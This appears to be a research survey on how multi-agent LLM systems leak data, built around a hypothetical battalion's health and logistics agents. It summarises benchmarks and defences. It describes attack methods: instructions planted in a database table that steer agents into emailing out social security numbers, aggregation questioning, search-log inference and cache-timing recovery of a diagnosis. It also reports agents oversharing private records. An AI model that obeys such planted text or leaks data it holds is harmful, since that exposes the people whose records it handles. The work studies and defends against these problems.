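Bhatt and colleagues, all at Microsoft, conclude that an organisation should stop trying to estimate what a model will reveal. They propose instead that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person is entitled to read every document in its fine-tuning data. The rule assumes that the model was trained only on public data before fine-tuning.

The rule works well with Bell and LaPadula's labels. A model trained on several documents gets the highest level among them and all of their compartments, and "no read up" determines who may use it. The rule gives the following results for the battalion's three agents, using the labels they had earlier.

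| Fine-tuning data | Label on the trained model | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| General army manuals | Controlled, no compartments | All three agents |
| Manuals and medical records | Controlled, {Health} | Health |
| Manuals and supply orders | Controlled, {Supply} | Logistics and intelligence |
| Manuals, supply orders and the plan | Secret, {Plan, Supply} | Intelligence |
| All of these | Secret, {Health, Plan, Supply} | None of the three |

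None of the agencies may use the model with the most knowledge, which is more or less the model that Mehta warned about.

The rule also covers recipients, because Bhatt and colleagues want everything in an output to be authorised for everyone who receives it. The health agent can use a model trained on medical records to answer a doctor, but it should not use that model to write to the supply depot. That message would have to come from a model trained only on manuals, or from ordinary software that puts the totals of 560 and 40 drug courses into a form.

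Need-to-know restrictions make the rule even stricter. Suppose the battalion uses two clinics, and each clinic's doctors may open only their own patients' records. Then no doctor at either clinic may use a model trained on both sets of records. A single Health compartment doesn't distinguish between the two sets, so an agency that applied the rule only to compartments would give doctors indirect access to the records of patients they do not treat.

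Someone also has to choose which permitted model is worth building. Bhatt and colleagues draw a line between each document and each person who may read it, then look for a group of documents and a group of people in which every possible line is present. Mathematicians call this a biclique, and any biclique gives a model that satisfies the rule. One way to choose is to take the biclique with the most lines. Suppose there are 100 manuals, 300 medical records, 200 supply orders and 10 planning documents, and count each function as one reader:

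- manuals for all three functions: 100 × 3 = 300 lines
- manuals and medical records for health: 400 × 1 = 400 lines
- manuals and supply orders for logistics and intelligence: 300 × 2 = 600 lines
- manuals, supply orders and the plan for intelligence: 310 × 1 = 310 lines

The count favours a supply model, so if the budget covers only one model, health gets none. The count doesn't measure how useful a document is, so an official would still need to decide whether that choice is sensible. Finding the largest biclique is also very slow when there are many documents. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company files, uses a shortcut. It takes each distinct access list as a candidate group of users, gathers every document that the whole group can read, adds anyone else who can read all of those documents, and compares the results.

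The rule works without assumptions about attackers or how models memorise. Someone entitled to see all the training data learns nothing forbidden from the model, even if it repeats that data word for word. An output filter can't guarantee this because it can't determine whether an answer derives from documents the reader isn't allowed to open. Paraphrases also get past it, as they do with a gateway's word filter.

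But the rule depends on accurate access lists. If an administrator has carelessly let logistics staff open clinic appointments, the rule will allow a model trained on those appointments. Access lists also change, so an officer who leaves the planning staff must lose access to the planning model on the same day as the planning files. The rule also doesn't prevent aggregation. A supply clerk who may open any order, but would never read thousands of them, could ask a model trained on all the orders which units seem to be preparing to operate in mountains.

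Details that appear once rarely came out in the experiments, so an agency could reasonably accept a less strict approach for data that does little harm if it leaks. That argument is hard to make for the plan, because a single successful extraction could get people killed.

### One model, several compartments

The simplest way to obey the rule is to train one model for each compartment, but people who belong to several compartments would need a model for their combination. Ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Most would never be needed, but even a few dozen copies of a large model are expensive to train and host.

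Adapters greatly reduce the memory the copies need. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a platform can attach to or detach from a model. The most common type leaves each large table of weights, *W*, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a typical adapter has about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. An agency could keep one public model in memory, with a medical adapter for the health agent and a supply adapter for the logistics agent.

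Researchers had worked out the basic designs before 2025. Tiwari and colleagues (2023) gave each body of restricted text its own module inside the model and switched on only the modules that a user was entitled to. AdapterSwap (2024), by Fleshman and colleagues, did something similar with adapters. It also made data easier to delete, because a developer could retrain one adapter and leave the rest alone. These designs satisfy Bhatt and colleagues' rule if the base model is public, only one adapter is used at a time, and the platform, not the model, chooses the adapter.

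The intelligence agent, though, is entitled to both supply orders and the plan, so it may need two adapters at once. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what it means for a model's answers to respect such permissions and proposes ways to measure it. One measure, the domain distinguishability index, tests whether a model behaves differently on a subject when the permission for that subject is switched on. The tests used public datasets, so the results show whether the mechanism works without putting anyone's secrets at risk.

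In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a platform merges adapters. They trained adapters for separate subjects, such as art and history, on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and averaged two or three adapters into one. A more sophisticated averaging method, meant to stop the adapters from interfering with each other, made almost no difference. On a hard set of factual questions, the merged adapters got only about 0.5% right with one model and 1.2% with the other, so they were of little use.

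On the distinguishability index, a score of 0.5 means that an observer does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect identification. Single adapters scored about 0.65 on average and merged ones about 0.61. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that splitting a model into adapters does not guarantee privacy, and that high-security uses still need something like differential privacy. However, the index doesn't measure how often data can be extracted. A score above chance can also be a sign that the permissions are having an effect, which is what Jayaraman and colleagues wanted to measure. The result means that merged adapters can't be called a proven barrier, but it doesn't show that a user without the plan adapter can recover the plan.

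DOMBA, a 2024 system by Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, combines the outputs of two models instead of their weights. Each model trains on a different part of the restricted data. For every next word, the system compares the two models' probabilities and produces one close to the lower of the two. Suppose the model that learned from the plan gives the true destination a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001. An ordinary average would be about 0.45, and the system would probably reveal the destination. DOMBA's result stays near 0.001. The system still produces Army jargon because both models have learned it. It is weak at protecting a secret that appears in both parts of the data, as a deployment date might if it is in both the plan and the supply orders. It also has to run two models for every word it writes.

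*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that builds in the compartments during a model's original training by adding small modules to each layer. General text trains the shared core. Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module, but trains the core only some of the time. The platform withholds the subject from a user by switching the module off.

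Researchers compared GRAM with separate models that had never seen the restricted subjects. Each score is the fraction of a standard model's training needed to reach the same performance, so a score of 1 matches a fully trained standard model. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on a topic that was switched on and 0.61 on one that was switched off, compared with 0.99 and 0.65 for the separate models. The switched-off score is well above zero because knowing English helps with any story.

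A more realistic test used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the restricted subjects. One GRAM model replaced five separate models and needed a fifth as much training. Ordinary adapters did about as well in that test, but they got worse when several were active together, while GRAM's modules did not. GRAM also handled missing labels better. When half the data was unlabelled, it scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Government files are unlikely to be perfectly labelled, so this could matter in practice.

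Roland and colleagues designed GRAM to withhold abilities, such as skill in virology, rather than individual secrets. In their realistic test, half of the restricted batches also updated the shared core, so a user with every module switched off would still be using weights trained on restricted text, which breaks Bhatt and colleagues' rule. A developer could stop those updates, but the modules would then learn less. The tests also measured average performance on a subject, and a model that is poor at supply planning can still contain a specific delivery date. An agency would most want to see someone try to extract planted secrets from a GRAM model with its modules switched off, but nobody has yet reported doing this.

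Other researchers leave everything in one set of weights and try to control what the model does with it. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to reason about permissions before it answers. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model's internal calculations towards what the user is allowed to know. It argues that specialist knowledge is too entangled with general ability for anyone to divide the weights cleanly. Roland and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for broad subjects, at least in models of up to 5 billion weights. Steering may help reduce accidental leaks among colleagues who trust each other. But for secrets it has the same weakness as suppression, because the forbidden data is still in the weights that everyone uses.

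### Training one model on another's outputs

An agency might avoid all this by training the shared model on another model's answers instead of on its sensitive files. A large model trained on the restricted data, the teacher, writes thousands of example answers. A smaller model, the student, trains on those answers and is shared with other agencies. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make cheap models.

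The obvious danger is that the answers contain secrets. If the teacher mentions the destination in 30 answers, the student trains on it 30 times, and Noor and colleagues' results apply as they would to any other text. A developer can search for answers that name the destination and remove them, but paraphrases are harder to find.

Training data can pass one model's traits to another even after careful filtering. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not in the right format and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed to a student in the same way when the researchers had deliberately trained the teacher to behave badly.

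The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model or closely related ones. The researchers gave a mathematical reason. If the teacher is a small step away from a shared starting point, and the student takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any text, the student's weights can't move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. In symbols, Δ_student · Δ_teacher ≥ 0, where Δ is each model's change in weights. The argument doesn't hold for unrelated models, because the same weight plays a different role in each.

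These experiments show broad traits passing between related models, but not secret facts. A preference for owls affects many answers, so even a slight shift towards it can be detected. The date 14 March is useful to an enemy only if it comes through exactly, and the number sequences would have to carry it along with everything else the teacher had learned. Such a transfer can't be ruled out, because in a small image model the student gained some of the teacher's skill at recognising handwritten digits from outputs unrelated to digits, though that is a general skill rather than a specific fact.

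A cautious agency can give the student the same label as its teacher, much as an official who paraphrases a secret report has to keep the report's markings. If the agency wants to give the student a lower label, it can review the teacher's answers as it would any other release and start the student from an unrelated company's model. Using an unrelated model should at least prevent the owl effect, and it would not be hard to arrange because the Pentagon already has models from several companies.

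## How does data leak through tools, memory and messages?

Agents can pass information to each other while they work, even if no agency trains a shared model on its files. Suppose Corporal Hughes is one of 40 soldiers in a battalion who need an alternative to the malaria drug mefloquine because of past depression. The logistics agent should receive only the total.

### Four paths for one diagnosis

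The simplest way to check an agent is to read its final output, the answer it gives its user. The table lists four paths by which Hughes's diagnosis reaches the logistics agent and what someone who reads only final outputs would see in each case.

| Path | What happens | What the final outputs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool argument (text an agent fills in when it uses a tool) | The health agent orders 40 courses through the supply system and explains in the comments box that Hughes and 39 others have had depression. The logistics agent reads the order. | A note to the doctor that the order has gone in |
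| Message | The health agent asks the logistics agent to find a supplier and attaches Hughes's record as background. | A delivery date |
| Shared memory | The health agent saves a note on why Hughes can't take mefloquine. Three weeks later, the platform copies the note into the logistics agent's context. | A routine stock report |
| Common search index | The platform indexes clinic letters and supply files together. The logistics agent searches for alternatives to mefloquine and gets Hughes's letter. | A list of suppliers |

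In all four cases, the diagnosis is in the logistics agent's context before that agent writes anything. A monitor of final outputs would detect the leak only if the agent repeated the diagnosis to a supply clerk. In the search index case, the health agent plays no part, and the leak occurs because the index returns files without checking who is requesting them.

Something like the second row has reportedly happened. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes an audit of healthcare workflows in real use. A scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but it had sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent that verified details. Nobody had attacked the system. The account doesn't name the organisation or give a date, so it is closer to an anecdote than a documented incident, but the same researchers then measured how often this happens.

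### Clean answers and leaking messages

AgentLeak is a set of 1,000 invented office tasks, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task comes with 29 sensitive facts, but the agents need only three of them. To book an appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Two specialists in each field judged which facts were necessary.

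The researchers ran every task with a single agent and again with two, a coordinator that hands out work and a worker that does it. They used five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A run counted as a leak if at least one unneeded fact appeared in the place they were checking. Software searched for exact markers and standard formats such as card numbers, and then another model judged whether the text conveyed a fact in different words. The model's check found 82% of the leaks, so a filter that looks only for exact text would miss most of them.

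| Where the researchers looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory the two agents shared | 46.7% |
| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final answers but increased them across the system as a whole. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final output was clean but a message or the memory contained information it shouldn't have. Since 68.9% of the two-agent runs leaked somewhere, an audit of outputs alone would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked (41.7 ÷ 68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

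Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 3.3% of final outputs and in the messages of 28.1% of runs. Mistral Large leaked most, at 47.5% and 96.2%. GPT-4o leaked in only 17.2% of final outputs but in the messages of 76.8% of runs. Of the four fields, healthcare had the highest rate of message leaks, at 87.1%.

Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. These figures suggest that most of the leakage in messages was ordinary oversharing, which even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent. The paper, however, attributes much of this leakage to the attacks, which half of the tasks included.

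AgentLeak counts an unneeded fact in a message as a leak even if both agents work for the same office and no outsider ever sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept that such a message breaks the rule of sharing only what a task requires but is not always a breach of confidentiality. That is a reasonable objection to the headline figure for a single office. It is a much weaker objection for the battalion, because the logistics agent shouldn't have Hughes's diagnosis.

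The 68.8% figure also doesn't mean that agents passed on most of what they held, because a run with one leaked fact counts the same as a run with 20. If leaks were independent, a 4.4% chance of leaking each of the 26 unneeded facts in a typical task would produce at least one leak in 1 − (1 − 0.044)²⁶ ≈ 69% of runs. They probably aren't independent, since an agent that pastes in a whole record leaks many facts at once, so the real rate per fact is likely to be higher.

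Tool arguments leaked at least as much as messages. In a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. System logs were even worse because they recorded the agents' working notes, including facts the agents had decided not to send.

In a separate set of tasks, a filter on final outputs cut leaks in those outputs from 48% to 1%, but leaks in messages and memory stayed at 31% because the filter didn't check them. Instructions to respect privacy reduced these internal leaks only to 29%. The researchers then built a filter that also checked messages and memory. In 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. That seems a worthwhile trade-off for medical records. But the filter relied on a list of the facts each task required,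 and an agency would have to write those lists itself, much as it has to define the fields on a gateway's form.

AgentLeak never used more than two agents in a run, and one of them was always in charge. This setup leaves out agents that deal with each other as equals and multiple users with different access rights. The models it tested are also about two years old.

### Why newer models still share too much

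*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) covers much of what AgentLeak leaves out. It tests eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 workplace tasks in which several people share one system. Every fact has two labels, one for whether the task requires it and one for which people may see it. For example, a task might require an order total that one of the people involved isn't allowed to see.

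The researchers compared three arrangements: one agent that serves everybody and has all the data, a separate agent for each person with a coordinator between them, and separate agents that contact each other directly. All the agents had firm instructions to protect privacy. These are the results for Fable 5.1 without memory.

| Arrangement | Unneeded facts passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong person | Needed facts gathered |
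|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 40.3% | 100% (by definition) | 98.7% |
| Separate agents and a coordinator | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% |
| Separate agents in direct contact | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% |

Separating the agents clearly helps, but partly because they share less of everything, including what the task needs. GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern, with leaks of unneeded facts falling from 19.3% to 11.9% between the first arrangement and the last. These percentages are shares of facts, whereas AgentLeak's are shares of runs, so the two can't be compared to tell whether models have improved since 2024. They also somewhat overstate how much leaks in a single attempt, because a fact counts as leaked if it got out in any of three attempts.

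The most useful result for the battalion is that some kinds of facts leak far more often than others. With one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, personal facts unrelated to the task leaked 0.2% of the time. Private details attached to a needed fact leaked 35.7% of the time, and facts that looked relevant but should have played no part in the decision leaked 42.9% of the time. Hughes's depression is an attached detail because it is the reason for the order, so a model might well mention it to a supply clerk even if it would never mention Hughes's divorce.

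This also suggests that a shared search index is risky, though none of these experiments tests one directly. A search engine returns whatever best matches the task, so it would tend to give the logistics agent the kind of fact that models handle worst.

Gupta and colleagues substantially reduced leaks by giving the model a cleaned version of each needed fact and a warning about the private part. But they point out that someone has to know in advance which part is private, which is the judgement the model was supposed to make. A filter that checks the agent's text before release is more realistic. The better of the two filters they tried cut unneeded facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but it also cut the share of needed facts that got through from 97% to about 78%.

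Giving agents memory can reduce leaks in messages while increasing leaks to the wrong person. Gupta and colleagues gave each agent, again running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a private store and access to a shared one, and let the model decide what to write in each. The share of needed facts that the agents gathered rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. Under the firmest privacy instructions, unneeded facts in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, largely because agents looked things up instead of asking. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong person rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the instructions.

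The health agent's note about mefloquine could easily end up in the shared store, because it looks useful to anyone who orders malaria drugs. If the platform gives each function its own store and doesn't offer the model a shared one, the agent can't save the note there. But an agent can still save whatever arrives in a message, and violations stayed high in the other memory arrangements the researchers tried.

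PiSAs starts each task with an empty memory, so it doesn't test the case in the table above, where a note resurfaces three weeks later in a different job. All the users and agents were cooperative, so the results don't cover attacks.

### Longer conversations and longer chains

Two agents that exchange several messages have more chances to reveal something. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,410 pairings in which one agent contacted another to get something done, such as dealing with a landlord or an employer. Each agent had its own memory, which held an average of 147 facts about an invented person. The agents were cooperating, and neither was told to extract anything. They ran on open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, all far smaller than the leading commercial models.

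In six-round conversations, the first agent fully stated about 1% to 4% of the facts that were inappropriate for the task. These rates are much lower than AgentLeak's, but even one leaked fact may be enough to harm Hughes. If 100 of the 147 facts are inappropriate, a 4% rate means four leaked facts per conversation.

The models that leaked least were also the least helpful. Llama 3.1 8B revealed 0.9% of the inappropriate facts and only 26% of the facts the task required. The thinking version of Qwen3 4B, which reasons at length before answering, revealed 4.0% and 41%. None of the seven models revealed a high proportion of the needed facts and a low proportion of the inappropriate ones. An instruction to complete the task at all costs raised leaks by 39%, which is relevant to offices writing standing instructions for their agents.

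When conversations went from one round to six, the leak rate of Qwen3 4B Thinking without privacy instructions tripled, from about 1.6% to 4.9%. This is the best-known result, but it does not hold generally. With privacy instructions, the same model's rate rose by about half, and the larger Qwen3 8B Thinking leaked no more in six rounds than in one. Within the six-round conversations, the leak rate per round generally peaked in the first or second round and then declined, so much of the leakage would happen before a limit on the number of messages took effect.

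Sharma and colleagues also varied the receiving model, but average leakage stayed between 2.3% and 2.6%. This suggests that the army should focus on what the health agent sends, because a more discreet logistics agent would not prevent the disclosure.

Information may also pass along a chain, with each agent working on the previous agent's output. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derive a limit on how much can leak out at the end. Agent *i* has a secret *Sᵢ* and produces an output *Oᵢ*. They measure leakage by mutual information, written *I*, which is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If each agent's output reveals at most εᵢ about its own secret, then for a chain of *N* agents

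I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1) ε₁ + 2^(N−2) ε₂ + … + ε_N.

In the upper bound on the total leak, the weight on each agent's leak doubles with every agent that comes after it. If every agent has the same limit ε, the total is at most 3ε for two agents and 31ε for five. An agency that approves each agent separately because each reveals only a little could therefore approve a chain that reveals much more.

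This is a ceiling, and real chains may stay well below it. In experiments with small models, LLaMA-7B's average leakage on medical questions roughly doubled, from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, while the ceiling rises about tenfold. The experiment averaged the agents' separate leaks instead of measuring everything the last output revealed, so it supports the claim that longer chains leak more but doesn't confirm the doubling at each step. The derivation also assumes that the agents' secrets are unrelated, but the battalion's are related because the plan determines both the drug orders and the clinic appointments.

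A chain of agents can't create knowledge about one soldier from nothing, even if the formula seems to imply that it can. If the health agent sends only the number 40, and no later agent has another source, later processing can't recover Hughes's name. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri likewise recommend the strictest control on the earliest agents.

Training the agents with a penalty for revealing their secrets cut average leakage in the five-agent chain from 1.05 to 0.14, and the success rate on harmless requests fell from 87% to 81%. Attempts to extract a secret still succeeded about 30% of the time, down from 79%. An agency that buys finished models would find this method hard to use, since it requires retraining them.

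### The confused deputy

The leaks described so far happen without anyone trying to steal data, but an attacker can also cause one deliberately. The supplier mentioned earlier, who hides instructions in a delivery note, can't open the battalion's medical records. But if the agent that reads the note is working for an officer who can, it may use the officer's access on the supplier's behalf. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with wide access that someone with less access can steer.

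Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OMNI-LEAK*, using a system in which an orchestrator agent divided each request among specialist agents. One specialist searched a staff database and another sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one that contained social security numbers. The search agent could reach the private table only when the person using the system was allowed to see it. For anyone else, the agent couldn't even detect that the table existed.

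The attacker placed hidden instructions in the public table. When someone with full access later asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the search agent read the planted text, fetched the private numbers and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to send them on. The email agent then sent them to the attacker. The access check correctly confirmed that the user was entitled to the data, but it could not determine whose instructions the agent was following.

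Each of the five models went through 3,000 runs. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the data about once in every four to nine questions, averaged over the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so once in every nine to 20, and the larger GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini almost never did. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the main test and often flagged the planted text as suspicious. But it leaked data between once in 78 and once in 500 questions when the researchers removed the email agent and changed the aim from emailing the data to copying it into the public table. Hiding the database's layout from the attacker helped only a little.

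Even a low attack success rate can be a serious problem. Naik and colleagues calculate that at one success in 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days, assuming each person asks about one question a day. Newer models may resist better than the 2025 models tested, but the tests used only ten fixed attack texts, and a determined attacker would write more.

The researchers also tested systems that combined two models. When GPT-4.1 mini ran the specialist agents and Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator, the attack worked on between about one in 16 and one in six questions. With the roles reversed, it worked on at most one in 84, and in several settings it never worked. In the first arrangement, GPT-4.1 mini, the weaker model, reworded the planted instructions when it passed them on, so Claude received what looked like an ordinary request from another agent.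 An agency that saves money by using a cheap model to read incoming documents and a better one as the orchestrator would be using the more vulnerable arrangement.

Naik and colleagues recommend placing monitors at every step between agents and alerting a person immediately when something looks suspicious. A monitor that reads messages has the same difficulty as the orchestrator if the wording looks innocent by the time it arrives. A stricter remedy is to label incoming text as untrusted and have the platform stop it from directing a search of medical records.

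A confused deputy problem can arise without anyone intending harm. A supply clerk curious about the odd order might ask the health agent why Hughes can't have mefloquine. If the agent answers from records that it is allowed to read but the clerk is not, the clerk has used the agent's access, perhaps without realising that the question was improper.

### Could the pill and kit orders reveal the operation?

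The earlier concern about aggregation was that orders for malaria pills and cold-weather kit might together reveal where the army is going. Suppose it could plausibly go to 50 places. Malaria is present in 20 of them, 15 are cold enough to require the kit, and three meet both conditions. Someone who sees only one of the orders still has at least 15 candidates, but someone who sees both has three.

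*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests whether agents will hand over information that is harmless alone but sensitive when combined. In each of its 119 scenarios, several agents hold separate tables. In one scenario, the first agent's table matches names to customer numbers, the second's lists purchases, and the third's lists insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that a man with no diagnosed heart condition has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and is probably worried about his heart.

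An attacking agent asked the questions one at a time. When the defending agents knew only their own tables, they kept the secret in 31% of sensitive cases with Qwen3-32B, 34% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% with GPT-5. In the other cases, the attacker learned at least part of the answer. These rates are close to a worst case because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to find out and in what order. A real spy would have to work out the plan, although questions to a supply system about pills, clothing and dates are easy to think of.

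The battalion's orders resemble the purchase records in that scenario. Unit numbers, like customer numbers, would link the pill order to the kit order, the delivery date and the rush of clinic appointments. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that an attacker who can question the agents could learn which unit is preparing to move and roughly when. Working out the destination from pills and warm clothing requires reasoning about geography rather than matching two tables, and the experiment doesn't measure how well a model would do that. A short list of possible destinations seems realistic, but a certain answer seems much less so.

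Patil and colleagues tried two main defences. In the first, before answering, each agent considers what the questioner might be trying to work out. This protected the secret in 89% to 97% of cases, but harmless requests succeeded only 53% to 62% of the time. In the second, the agents pool the history of questions and answers, and any one of them can veto a reply. This protected the secret in 86% to 90% of cases, and harmless requests succeeded 66% to 70% of the time.

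Pooling works better because no single agent can see the pattern in questions put to several. But to notice that someone is assembling a picture of the deployment, the logistics agent would have to see what that person has asked the health and intelligence agents, and what those agents replied. The defence would need its own shared store of sensitive information, with all the risks of the shared memory above. A separate monitor that can read all the histories but can't pass them to any of the agents might be safer, though Patil and colleagues didn't test one.

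An outsider may be able to learn private information from an agent's web searches without questioning the agent. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested an observer that saw only a research agent's searches, as a search company or anyone with access to its logs might. The agent's 1,001 tasks combined private company documents with public web pages. In one example, two searches were about a retailer's growth in online traffic and the next included the figure 15%, so the observer could infer the company's private growth figure. A logistics agent that searched for suppliers of a particular malaria drug, and then for boots that work at −20°C, would give an observer similar clues.

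With a small model, Qwen3 4B, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34% of tasks. Telling the model to be careful reduced this to 25.5%, mainly because the model searched less. Training it only to answer correctly raised its success rate from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised the leak rate to 51.8%. When Gurung and colleagues added a penalty for searches that revealed private information, the model succeeded on 58.1% of tasks and leaked information in 6.5%. It still searched the web more often than the original model, but it named the company in 17% of its searches instead of 43%.

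Ordinary work should leak less, because the tasks were designed so that private facts would lead to web searches, and the observer saw every search in order. But the measured leak rate also depends on the observer. When the researchers replaced it with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, the rate for the untrained agent on the same 100 tasks rose from 38% to 52%. Part of that increase may come from the scoring, because Opus also judged whether its own guesses were correct. But if better models do infer more from the same searches, logged searches that seem harmless now could reveal private facts to a later model.

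## Can a common vendor connect what agencies keep apart?

A company that runs agents for several agencies may keep a record of what each agent searched for, read and wrote. Even if the battalion's health and logistics agents share no model, tool or memory, an engineer with access to that record could read about Corporal Hughes's depression and then look up the kit orders.

### What a vendor keeps

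US agencies can use contracts to limit a common vendor's ability to connect their information. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules on buying AI. According to a summary by JD Supra, a legal news service, vendors should collect and retain agency information only when the contract makes it necessary, and may not train publicly or commercially available models on non-public agency data without the agency's express consent.

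The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, has since written a more detailed clause for large language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives its effective date as 19 October. The clause covers agents and overrides a vendor's terms of service where they conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The last column of this table draws on these rules and ordinary security practice.

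| What the vendor may hold | How it could connect two functions | What can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Staff or software can search stored conversations from both | Limits on use; separate storage and encryption keys |
| Logs | One record shows what both agents did and when | Logs that leave out content; a separate log store for each function |
| Abuse-monitoring records | Reviewers see suspicious conversations from every customer | A ban on human review; monitoring by the agency itself |
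| Caches | Response times reveal that someone else sent similar text | A separate cache for each function |
| Credentials | One theft opens every connected system | Narrow, short-lived credentials in separate stores |
| Support access | One engineer can open several agencies' systems | Access only as far as the contract requires; agency approval of each session |
| Data kept for product improvement | A later product draws on both | A ban on training and reuse; certified deletion |

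Companies that monitor for abuse may keep suspicious conversations for their staff to review, and a plan for a military operation could easily look suspicious. The intelligence agent's most sensitive prompts may therefore be the most likely to reach a reviewer.

The June 2026 draft of GSA's clause tried to prevent this by requiring "eyes off" handling. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the requirements included automated processing without human review, access controls that stop staff from viewing government data, and audit logs that don't capture it. The draft also required vendors to separate government data from non-government customers' data. Letson and colleagues mention no requirement to separate one agency's data from another's. A vendor could not give one agency's data to another agency, but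 it could apparently store both agencies' logs together.

The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance use government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Someone has to decide what is necessary, just as someone has to decide who needs to know.

The final clause also covers aggregation. It defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. A daily count of one unit's questions about malaria drugs could fit that definition even if the vendor had deleted every prompt.

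### What a cloud authorisation covers

A contract mostly relies on the vendor to keep its promises, so the government also assesses cloud services before using them. Federal agencies do this through a programme called FedRAMP, in which assessors check a service against security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. One control requires the service to prevent unauthorised transfers of information through shared resources, such as memory that another customer has just used. NIST's notes on the control exclude covert timing channels, so a service can pass without being tested for leaks through response times.

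The Defense Department's own cloud security guide has long required Level 5 services to run on hardware physically separate from that of customers outside the federal government. Federal customers may share hardware, with only software separating them. Level 6 services need cleared staff and infrastructure dedicated to classified work, but the guide again requires only software separation between customers.

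These rules separate tenants, the cloud industry's word for customers with their own accounts and data. If a whole department is one tenant, the rules don't separate its health office from its logistics office.

The tenancy rules also don't cover what an agent does with its authorized access. A service could meet all of them and still let an agent paste Hughes's record into a message to the supply depot, because the agent's account has permission to make the request.

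### Learning a prompt from its response time

Before a model answers, it processes every word of the prompt and stores the results in what is called the key-value cache. The results for each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, a vendor can reuse the stored results for the shared opening, which saves money and time. The first word of the answer then arrives sooner, so an attacker who times it can tell that the opening was already in the cache. If the attacker has never sent that text, another user probably has.

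Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One test account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical, and the researchers compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts. They repeated this 250 times and counted a difference only if the probability of it arising by chance was below one in 100 million. They detected caching at eight companies, and at seven of them unrelated customers shared a cache. At most of the services, an attacker could distinguish cached from uncached prompts with an average precision of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

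Confirming a guess is much easier than recovering an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached word. Each attempt also contaminates the evidence, because sending a guess puts it in the cache. However, they warn that standard forms with blanks for personal details may be easier to attack.

Suppose the health agent's prompts contain 1,000 words of instructions, a soldier's name, one of 20 diagnoses and 1,000 words of guidance, in that order. A supply clerk who knows this format, shares the cache and can send raw text to the model could try all 20 diagnoses with Hughes's name. Nineteen of the prompts would stop matching the cached one at the diagnosis. The one with the correct diagnosis would match through the end of the guidance, so its answer should start noticeably sooner.

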